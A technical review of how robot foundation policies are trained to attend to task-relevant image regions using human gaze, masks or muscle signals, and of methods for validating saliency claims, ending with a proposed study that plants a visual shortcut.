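Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, use masks based on human judgement rather than gaze. Annotators click on the relevant things in one frame of a video, and software tracks them through the rest. A small network learns from these examples to predict a mask from images and an instruction. The team then trains each policy with a penalty on the squared difference between its attention and the mask. Despite the word "foveated" in the title, the policy's camera images stay equally sharp everywhere.

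They tested four models on eight simulated tasks, and π0.5 on five real ones such as assembling furniture and folding cloth. *GazeAct* also used π0.5, so the gains can be compared.

| Target for attention | Tasks | Gain in familiar scenes | Gain in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' gaze (Pani and colleagues) | 18 real | 11 points | 10 points |
| Masks (Sun and colleagues) | 8 simulated | 6 points | 30 points |
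| Masks (Sun and colleagues) | 5 real | 9 points | 27 points |

Masks brought much larger gains in changed scenes, as one would expect if the ordinary policy had been attending to the wrong things. But Sun and colleagues mostly added irrelevant objects, which masks teach a policy to disregard, while Pani and colleagues also moved the cup and plate. An object that first appears in the test can distract a policy, but it isn't a shortcut, because the policy can't have learned to rely on it. The closest test of a shortcut was putting a garment in a closet whose right-hand door had always been closed in training. With that door open, the ordinary policy succeeded in 23 per cent of trials and the one trained with masks in 53 per cent.

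These masks include the robot. Gong and colleagues likewise trained a separate detector to find the gripper when their usual one missed it. Both teams chose to include a part that a gaze map of people using their own hands would mostly leave out.

The work by Sun and colleagues also helps to explain why strong gaze penalties do harm. They checked at each training step whether the penalty and the action loss pulled the network's parameters in opposing directions. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 steps. Whenever it did, they removed the part of the penalty's pull that worked against the action loss:

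g′ = g − (g · a / |a|²) a

where g is the gradient of the penalty and a that of the action loss. Without this correction, training became unstable. With it, π0.5's attention came to match the annotators' masks almost completely, with an overlap of 0.93 compared with 0.17 for ordinary training, and the policy still improved. Close alignment with a target is therefore not harmful in itself. Applying the same correction to a strong gaze penalty would show whether the collapse in *GazeAct* came from conflicting gradients or from what the gaze maps leave out.

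### Muscle signals that sharpen attention

*Robo-EMG* uses a training signal that contains no information about places in the image. Ten operators wore eight sensors on the hand, forearm and upper arm that recorded electrical activity in their muscles while they controlled a robot. During training, in addition to the movements, π0.5 had to predict a 128-number summary of this activity from its image and language features. Average success on nine real tasks rose from 40.9 to 58.9 per cent.

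The policy's attention also became more concentrated. Its entropy, scaled so that 1 means equal attention to every patch and 0 means all attention on one patch, fell from 0.753 to 0.412. On a grid of 256 patches, that is like going from attention spread equally over 65 patches to attention spread equally over 10.

The policy that learned to predict muscle activity had sharper heatmaps and a higher success rate, although nothing told it where to look. Learning to predict muscle activity may have led the network to represent the objects and forces involved in the next movement, with focused attention as a by-product. Gaze training could work partly in the same way, since gaze also carries information about what the operator is about to do. Sharper heatmaps may therefore not fully explain the higher success rates in papers on gaze training, though these papers often present the two together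 as if they did.

The 18-point gain is larger than the 10.5-point gain in *GazeAct*, but the tasks and demonstrations differ, so the figures don't show that training with muscle signals works better than training with gaze.

### Removing detail where people don't look

A gaze penalty leaves the camera images intact, so a policy can still use any detail it needs. Foveation is a harsher test because it removes detail away from the gaze point. Pani and Yang's foveated policy scored 78.5 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial, down from 85.9 without foveation, and did worse on all ten tasks. The largest drop, nearly 15 points, was on the task with the bowl in the drawer.

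Chuang and colleagues, who had better results, compared their 20 foveated patches with both 324 small uniform patches and 20 large uniform ones. The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. Each figure uses the best of ten training checkpoints, so all are somewhat too high.

| Images | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 324 small patches | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| 20 large patches | 66.3% | 36.0% |
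| 20 foveated patches, separate gaze predictor | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| 20 foveated patches, gaze predicted along with the actions | 62.7% | 50.2% |

Putting the small patches where a person would look clearly helps when a policy has only 20 patches. The better foveated policy scored 4 to 5 points higher than one with 324 small patches, and distractors hurt both about equally. The difference disappeared on a real robot, where the foveated policy succeeded in 40 per cent of trials and the uniform one in 44 per cent, averaged over two tasks. With distractors, the rates were 35 and 33 per cent.

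Chuang and colleagues train the encoder on foveated images, but their setup also differs from Pani and Yang's in other ways. They give the policy the coordinates of the predicted gaze point, which may help by themselves, and their camera sits on a moving arm that imitates the operator's head.

Foveation failed most clearly when the robot had to look from a package to a small hook at the edge of the view. The policy that predicted gaze along with its actions succeeded in 30 per cent of these trials, compared with 68 per cent for the policy that used 324 small patches. Blurring made the hook hard to find, so the policy struggled to look at it. People's vision is also blurred at the edge, but they have a lifetime of practice in choosing where to look next.

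### Is human gaze special?

Training a policy to attend to relevant parts of the image makes it more successful. Several teams have found this with different models and robots, which suggests that poorly directed attention makes ordinary policies less successful. It is much less clear that they do worse because they attend differently from *people*. Pani and colleagues found that recorded gaze worked better than every alternative they tried, but they did not try a mask of the objects that the task requires. Both Sun and colleagues and Gong and colleagues used such masks with good results, but with different losses and demonstrations from those Pani and colleagues used.

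The missing control in these papers is a policy trained on the *GazeAct* demonstrations with the same loss, but with a mask of the cup and plate in place of the operator's gaze. The mask would need to be about as blurred and concentrated as the gaze map. λ should also be tuned separately for each target, because the best value for gaze may not suit a mask. If the mask did equally well, gaze would be a convenient way to label objects, and its resemblance to human attention would not matter. A second mask that included the gripper could do better than either gaze or the first mask.

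If training with human gaze worked better than training with a simple object mask, the timing of gaze might be the reason. An operator looks at the cup first and the plate later, whereas the mask marks both throughout. Researchers could test this by shuffling each demonstration's gaze maps in time and moving each gaze point to its object's position in the new frame. The policy would still learn which objects people look at, but not when they look at them. If the shuffled maps worked as well as the originals, the order of human gaze would not be contributing to the improvement.

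Such comparisons need many trials, because good targets are likely to produce similar success rates. A team would need about 1,250 trials per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70 and 75 per cent. Six tasks with 100 trials each provide 600, roughly half that number.

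## What ground truth could validate a saliency claim about a physical robot?

Comparing success rates can show which training target works best, but not whether a heatmap of the finished policy is accurate. That requires ground truth, an answer that someone knows independently of the heatmap. Which answer is needed depends on the claim. For example, if a heatmap highlights a blue bowl, someone might claim that the policy uses the bowl and also that it shouldn't. The first claim is about the network, while the second depends on the task.

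### What a policy uses and what it ought to use

Gerigk and colleagues define a shortcut in a way that keeps these claims apart. They divide the camera image into U, the visual information that the task requires, and Z, an irrelevant cue that goes along with the task in the training data. T is the task named in the instruction, and A is the action:

intended policy: π(A | U, T)

shortcut policy: π(A | U, Z)

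In a shortcut policy, the cue replaces the instruction. Moving the bowl can show whether a policy uses the bowl as a cue. Whether the policy should use it depends on whether the bowl belongs to U or to Z, and a person has to decide that because no experiment on the network can.

Human gaze can only help sort the scene into U and Z. It can't confirm that the policy uses anything, because an operator's eye movements contain no information about the network. The sorting would also be incomplete, because gaze misses what operators track in peripheral vision and would tend to put the gripper in Z.

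Masks drawn by people are a better standard for what a policy ought to use, because the annotators can include the gripper. Sun and colleagues compare a policy's attention with such masks and treat poor overlap as a sign of shortcut learning. That inference depends on the masks marking what the policy ought to use and on the attention map showing what it does use. The masks can't establish that the attention map is faithful, because they only record which regions the annotators consider relevant.

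A claim about what a policy uses also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers explain game-playing agents with saliency maps and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable. For example, "The policy focuses on the bowl" is hard to refute, but a researcher could easily test the prediction "If the bowl moves ten centimetres to the left, the gripper will too."

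### Blurring parts of the image at random

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, estimate what a policy uses with the Interventional Significance Score. Their paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The policy first predicts an action from the intact camera images. A program then lays a 7 by 7 grid over the image and decides at random, cell by cell, whether to keep the image sharp or replace it with a blurred copy. The policy predicts an action from this patchwork, and the program squares the difference between the two actions. Every blurred cell is credited with that squared difference. After 100 random patchworks, the program adds up each cell's credits:

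score = Σ (1 − m) ‖a − a*‖² / (N(1 − p))

Here a* is the action for the intact image and a is the action for one patchwork. For a given cell, m is 1 if it stayed sharp and 0 if the program blurred it. N is the number of patchworks, and p is the chance that a cell stays sharp. Zhang and colleagues call p the masking ratio and set it to 0.3, but in this formula that value means each patchwork blurs about 70 per cent of the image.

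Suppose an image has three parts, showing the cup, the bowl and the wall, and the program makes four patchworks with p = 0.5.

| Blurred parts | Squared change in action |
|---|---|
| Cup and bowl | 10 |
| Cup and wall | 9 |
| Bowl and wall | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Dividing each part's total by two gives 9.5 for the cup, 5.5 for the bowl and 5 for the wall. The order is right, but the wall gets more than half the cup's score, even though blurring it has no effect of its own, because it was blurred in a patchwork that also blurred the cup. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the scores only to rank regions. Luck can still affect the ranking, because the program divides by the expected number of blurs per cell, 70, rather than the actual number. A cell blurred 75 times would score about 15 per cent higher than an equally important cell blurred 65 times.

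The Nuisance Mass Ratio then compares the score with what the policy should use. A simulator labels every pixel as part of the robot, part of the task's objects and supports, or nuisance, such as walls, reflections and distractors. The ratio is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that are nuisance. If 1,000 pixels make up the top tenth and 300 of them show the wall, the ratio is 0.3. Gaze maps could replace the labels, but they would again miss the gripper.

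### What the score has shown so far

Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 from its training and 23 new ones. The policy succeeded less often on tasks with a higher nuisance ratio, with a correlation of −0.77. They tried five cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of pixels to the top 20 per cent, and highlight the 10 per cent cut-off, which gave the strongest correlation. The others also gave negative correlations, so this choice probably exaggerates the result only a little.

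It is less clear that reliance on nuisance regions caused the failures. π0.5 succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on familiar tasks and 24 per cent on new ones. In an unfamiliar scene, the policy's predictions may be so unstable that blurring any part of the image changes them, and this instability may also cause the failures. Small objects are harder to grasp, and they also leave more background in the image, which raises the ratio even for a random map. Calculating the correlation separately for familiar and new tasks, and comparing the ratios with those for a random map, would help to rule out these explanations.

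In a separate test of fidelity, Zhang and colleagues altered the nuisance regions of 1,000 recorded episodes by changing their texture, warping them or covering patches. They then measured whether the saliency map changed more when the predicted action changed more.

| Saliency map | Correlations for the three kinds of change |
|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention weights | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
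| Length of each patch's vector | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

The score did best each time, but the comparison favoured it. The attention weights came from the last layer of the image encoder, before the image and instruction combine, so the result is weak evidence about attention from the action tokens. The patch test covered the image with the same kind of random blurred grid that the score uses. More fundamentally, a map can change whenever the action changes and still highlight the wrong place.

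Blurring is also an imperfect way to remove information. A patchwork of sharp and blurred areas looks unlike anything in the training data, so the action may change just because the image is strange. Blurring can also remove too little, since a blurred blue bowl is still a blue smear in the same place and a blurred white wall is still white. If a policy chose its movement by the wall's colour, the score could miss that shortcut almost completely.

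Squaring the change in action works best when there is one good movement. If a policy could grasp a cup equally well from either side, a trivial blur might switch it from left to right, and the score would be large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they tested only one policy. Scoring one frame takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary prediction. Their policy predicts 2.5 times a second, so analysing a 30-second run would take about six and a half minutes. That is practical for recordings from a real robot but too slow to do while the robot moves. The nuisance ratio would also need a program to label the real images, and labelling errors would carry over into the ratio.

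### Rerunning the whole task

A score for a single frame measures how much the next movement changes, which may have little to do with whether the task succeeds. Suppose hiding the wall shifts the gripper by three centimetres in mid-air, while hiding the cup's handle shifts it by one centimetre just before the fingers close. If the score is the squared change, the wall gets 9 and the handle gets 1. But the policy can correct the mid-air shift when it receives new images, while the shift at the handle may make the fingers miss. Small errors can also grow, for example if the wrist camera turns slightly and the cup leaves its view.

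*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore measures success in closed loop. It tests OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks and divides one successful run of each task into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movements changed. The policy has four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, joint readings and the instruction. Each block is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during phase two, so a run with five phases has 20 blocks.

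Kim and Park delete a block by replacing its input with something uninformative, such as an average image or an empty instruction. To measure what each block contributes, they start with every block deleted and restore them one at a time in random order, rerunning the task from the same starting position after each step. If the robot fails without the wrist camera in phase two and succeeds once it is restored, that block gets one point. If restoring it turns success into failure, it loses one. The block's average score over 128 random orders estimates its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

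In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between neighbouring phases. On LIBERO-Goal, for example, the instruction mattered most early, while the wrist camera and joint readings became more important later. An importance map averaged over a whole run would not show these changes.

To check their ranking, Kim and Park deleted the top one to five blocks and measured how much success fell. They also kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained. They compared the results with those from a ranking based on the immediate change in action. The figures below are roughly averages over the five steps.

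| Ranking based on | Success lost by deleting top blocks | Success from keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring blocks in random orders | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Deleting one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Measuring the immediate change in action did far better than chance but clearly worse than the full closed-loop method. Deleting one block at a time, also in closed loop, was about as good as the full method at finding blocks whose deletion causes failure. It requires only 21 conditions for 20 blocks, while the full method requires 2,688 runs. The full method was better at finding blocks that work together, although five blocks were rarely enough to complete a task.

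The reruns also show how a policy can recover when an input is missing. In some pairs of blocks, the later input seemed to act as a backup for the earlier one. Its average contribution to success across these pairs rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier input was missing. The robot often succeeded without returning to its original path, so a large, lasting change in movement doesn't necessarily mean the missing input was essential.

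*IMPACT-VLA* can't validate a heatmap as it stands, because it deletes whole camera images and so can't show whether the policy relied on the cup or the bowl. Agrawal and colleagues delete image patches in closed loop, reselecting the patches for each chunk of actions, and compare the result with hiding random regions of the same size. That control matters because hiding a fifth of an image could cause failures regardless of which patches were hidden.

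In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), hiding the gripper harmed all six policies more than hiding the target object did. Corrupting the images during the grasp had little effect, perhaps because the gripper was already in place, but corrupting them during reaching or transport did more damage. Hiding the target had a small effect, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it caused a 76-point drop for π0.5. Differences in how the two studies hid the objects may account for part of that gap.

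*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) removes robot parts or objects from one camera view and leaves the other view unchanged. It includes a rendering control, which helps separate the effect of losing an object from that of editing the image. π0.5 still succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time when the gripper's palm was the only part of the robot visible in the scene camera. This finding is much more specific than a saliency map that highlights the whole arm.

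### Changes with a known right answer

The tests so far measure how much an action or success rate changes, but not whether the action changes in the right direction. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of inputs with known correct responses. Some edits, such as adding an object away from the robot's path, should not change the action. Others, such as moving the target, should change it by a known amount. To find that amount, experts record the task from the same starting state with and without the change.

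The team then calculates two numbers. R is the size of the response to irrelevant edits, relative to the size of the correct action. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes in the right direction. They combine these as

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

Suppose the target moves ten centimetres to the right, and the policy moves six centimetres to the right and five forwards. S is 0.6, because the forward movement doesn't count. If an irrelevant object shifts a 20-centimetre movement by two centimetres, R is 0.1 and the score is 0.72. A policy that ignores the image has an R of zero, but its S is also zero, so it scores zero.

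Liu and colleagues calculated this score from 100 real scenes and tested π0.5 on a real robot. In separate trials, they checked how often an object near the wrist camera diverted the robot from its target.

| Training | Success in 50 trials | Visual score | Diverted in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.28 | 68% |
| More detailed instructions | 54% | 0.30 | 62% |
| Distractors added to wrist images | 52% | 0.51 | 36% |

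The two modified versions had almost the same success rate, but nearby objects diverted one of them far more often, a difference that the visual score did reveal. Training on images with added distractors probably made the visual score's irrelevant edits more familiar, which could inflate the 0.51, but the separate trials suggest that the improvement is real.

A test also needs to show what failure and success would look like. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed identical simulated scenes and named a different target each time. Ten policies followed every instruction in 3.9 per cent of 1,000 scenes, whereas choosing at random, regardless of the instructions, would have succeeded in 16 per cent. The policies did worse than chance because they tended to prefer the same object whatever the instruction. An agent based on GPT-6 reached 88 per cent, which shows that the scenes were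 solvable.

*ManipScope* also describes a case in which replacing a policy's internal vectors changed its predicted actions but did not show that it was now pursuing the other goal. The Interventional Significance Score would count such a change as a large effect. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) sets a stricter standard by predicting where the robot will reach. If the policy receives internal information about object locations from a different layout, it should reach for the requested object's location in that layout. A similar test could check a heatmap that highlights the plate by moving the plate and seeing whether the point where the robot releases the cup moves with it.

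### The bookshelf task

In most robot data, nobody knows which shortcuts exist, but an experimenter can plant one, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues and Gong and colleagues did to test training methods. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) planted one in a task where a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The arm could pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, but had to pull vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book wouldn't fall. The 120 demonstrations linked these movements to the colour of the background.

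| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

Both movements were equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally even though a book was on top, and the book fell.

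Agia and colleagues found the problem without heatmaps, by estimating how much each demonstration had raised or lowered the policy's success. They removed the half with the worst estimates, and the new policy succeeded in 84 per cent of trials. A rival method, Demo-SCORE, used a classifier trained to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and it appears to have wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top. This mistake is easy to make because the white background was present in every test and so could not distinguish success from failure. Comparing a policy's heatmaps in successful and failed runs could mislead researchers in the same way.

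A false cue in the data doesn't prove that a policy learned it. In Gerigk and colleagues' camera experiment, SmolVLA never took the shortcut that the other models learned from the same data. The jump from 44 to 84 per cent isn't full proof either, since removing horizontal pulls would make vertical ones more likely whatever cue the policy used to choose between them. The direct check is to leave the book on top, change the background from white to dark, and see whether the robot switches from a horizontal to a vertical pull.

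After that check, the bookshelf could be a good test for saliency methods if a second policy were trained on balanced data, in which each background appears equally often with each movement. A useful method should highlight the background for the policy that relies on it, and the book on top for the policy that relies on the book. These highlights should appear while the pull is being selected, since the background may have no influence once the book is moving. A method that highlights the background for both policies would give a false alarm for the one that relies on the book.

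Human gaze would probably help here, because people would look at the book on top to decide how to pull. A heatmap that highlighted the wall would then disagree with gaze for the right reason. But a method based on blurring probably wouldn't highlight the wall, because a white wall stays white when blurred.

### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

A tester who knows about the white background may see its influence in any heatmap with a few bright patches on the wall. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, in which the user doesn't know about the cue. They trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and found that three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, were ineffective at revealing them, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background.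 Saliency maps also sometimes indicated a spurious cue in models that didn't rely on one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of models that rely on a planted cue with those of models that don't, and concludes that some methods may detect unknown cues. This comparison measures whether the explanations contain the information needed to detect a cue. But a person with one robot and one heatmap may still be unable to find the cue, because they have no model without it for comparison.

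Neither study tested robots, but together they suggest how to run a fair trial. The people who read the heatmaps shouldn't know whether the experimenter planted a cue, or which one. They should also see policies without shortcuts, so the experimenter can count false alarms. The older sanity checks with randomised networks can't replace such a trial, because they don't test whether a map helps someone find an unknown shortcut.

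### What each standard proves and costs

The table compares the main standards. "Real robot" means that someone could apply the standard to real hardware at a reasonable cost.

| Standard | What it can establish | Main cost | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | Skilled people look at an object, so the task probably requires it | Eye tracker and practised operators | Yes |
| Relevance masks | Annotators consider an object relevant | Labelling, or a simulator | Yes, with some labelling errors |
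| Random blurring (Zhang and colleagues) | The next action depends on detail in a region | 5.18 seconds per frame | Yes, on recorded images |
| Paired edits (Liu and colleagues) | The action changes when it should, and in the right direction | Expert recordings for each change | Yes |
| Closed-loop deletion (Kim and Park) | Success depends on an input in a given phase | About 2,700 runs per task | Only in a reduced form |
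| Planted shortcut | A saliency method can find a known false cue | New demonstrations, training and trials | Yes |

The number of real trials needed is the main obstacle to closed-loop tests on hardware. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well real robots follow spatial instructions, uses 900 runs per policy, or 2,700 for the three policies that completed it. *IMPACT-VLA* would need about 2,700 runs for a single task with five phases. At one minute per run, that is 45 hours of robot time, and someone would have to reset the table after each run. Deleting only a few blocks or objects that a heatmap highlights would take far fewer runs.

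Physical changes have an advantage over edited images because moving a real bowl changes its position, shadow and reflections in every camera at once. But nobody can put the other objects back in exactly the same places, so a fair comparison also needs trials in which someone picks up the bowl and returns it to its original spot. These trials show how much the robot's movement varies when nothing relevant has changed.

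### A study with the same table for people and policies

A study of human gaze and robot attention could combine these standards. The robot faces a cup, a red plate, a white plate and a blue bowl. The instruction is to put the cup on one of the plates, which change sides from trial to trial. Operators control the arm while watching the image from one fixed camera, and an eye tracker records their gaze. The policy receives the same image and instruction, with no other camera views, so gaze points don't have to be transferred between cameras. Every operator practises until their times stop improving, so that they don't watch the gripper merely because the controls are new.

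The bowl is the planted cue. In one set of demonstrations, it is always beside the requested plate. In the other set, it is beside each plate equally often, whatever the instruction. Because the same data may not produce the same shortcut every time, the team trains ten policies on each set from different random starting points. It then tests all 20 policies with four physical changes to scenes in which the bowl starts beside the requested plate.

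| Change | Correct response | Response of a policy that follows the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the bowl and put it back | None | None |
| Move the bowl to the other plate | None | Goes to the wrong plate |
| Swap the plates and leave the bowl | Goes to the requested plate's new place | Goes to the wrong plate |
| Hide the bowl behind a small screen | None | May choose either plate |

Ten trials per change would take 800 runs for all 20 policies, fewer than *Spa-Bench* uses for a single policy. A few more runs with the screen beside an empty part of the table would show whether the screen itself disturbs the policies.

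The operators do the same trials. If they never look at the bowl, but when the screen hides it they knock it over or slow down, they had been using it without looking at it, and the policy's attention to the bowl shouldn't count as a mismatch. The team could also hide the requested plate from both people and policies at different moments, to find out how long each can go without seeing it.

Before the physical tests, the team makes heatmaps for every policy in the unchanged scene, at the moment the arm starts to move towards one of the plates. These should include attention from the action tokens, gradient maps and the Interventional Significance Score, along with maps from an untrained network. Volunteers who don't know about the planted cue then predict, for each policy, whether any object will mislead the robot and, if so, which one. Half of them see only the policy's heatmap, and the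 other half also see the operators' gaze map.

The physical tests then show which policies the volunteers should have flagged. If ten policies follow the bowl and ten don't, a volunteer who flags eight of the first ten and two of the others has done better than chance. Luck would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. If volunteers with gaze maps find more of the policies that follow the bowl without raising more false alarms, comparing attention with gaze helps to reveal shortcuts. If they do no better, either the heatmap alone is enough or neither map is much use, and the volunteers' scores would show which.

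The team could repeat the study with the tablecloth's colour as the planted cue. The cue would surround every object, including those that people look at, and blurring would leave it almost unchanged. Gaze would probably help much less than with the bowl, but replacing the tablecloth would still show whether the policy relied on its colour.
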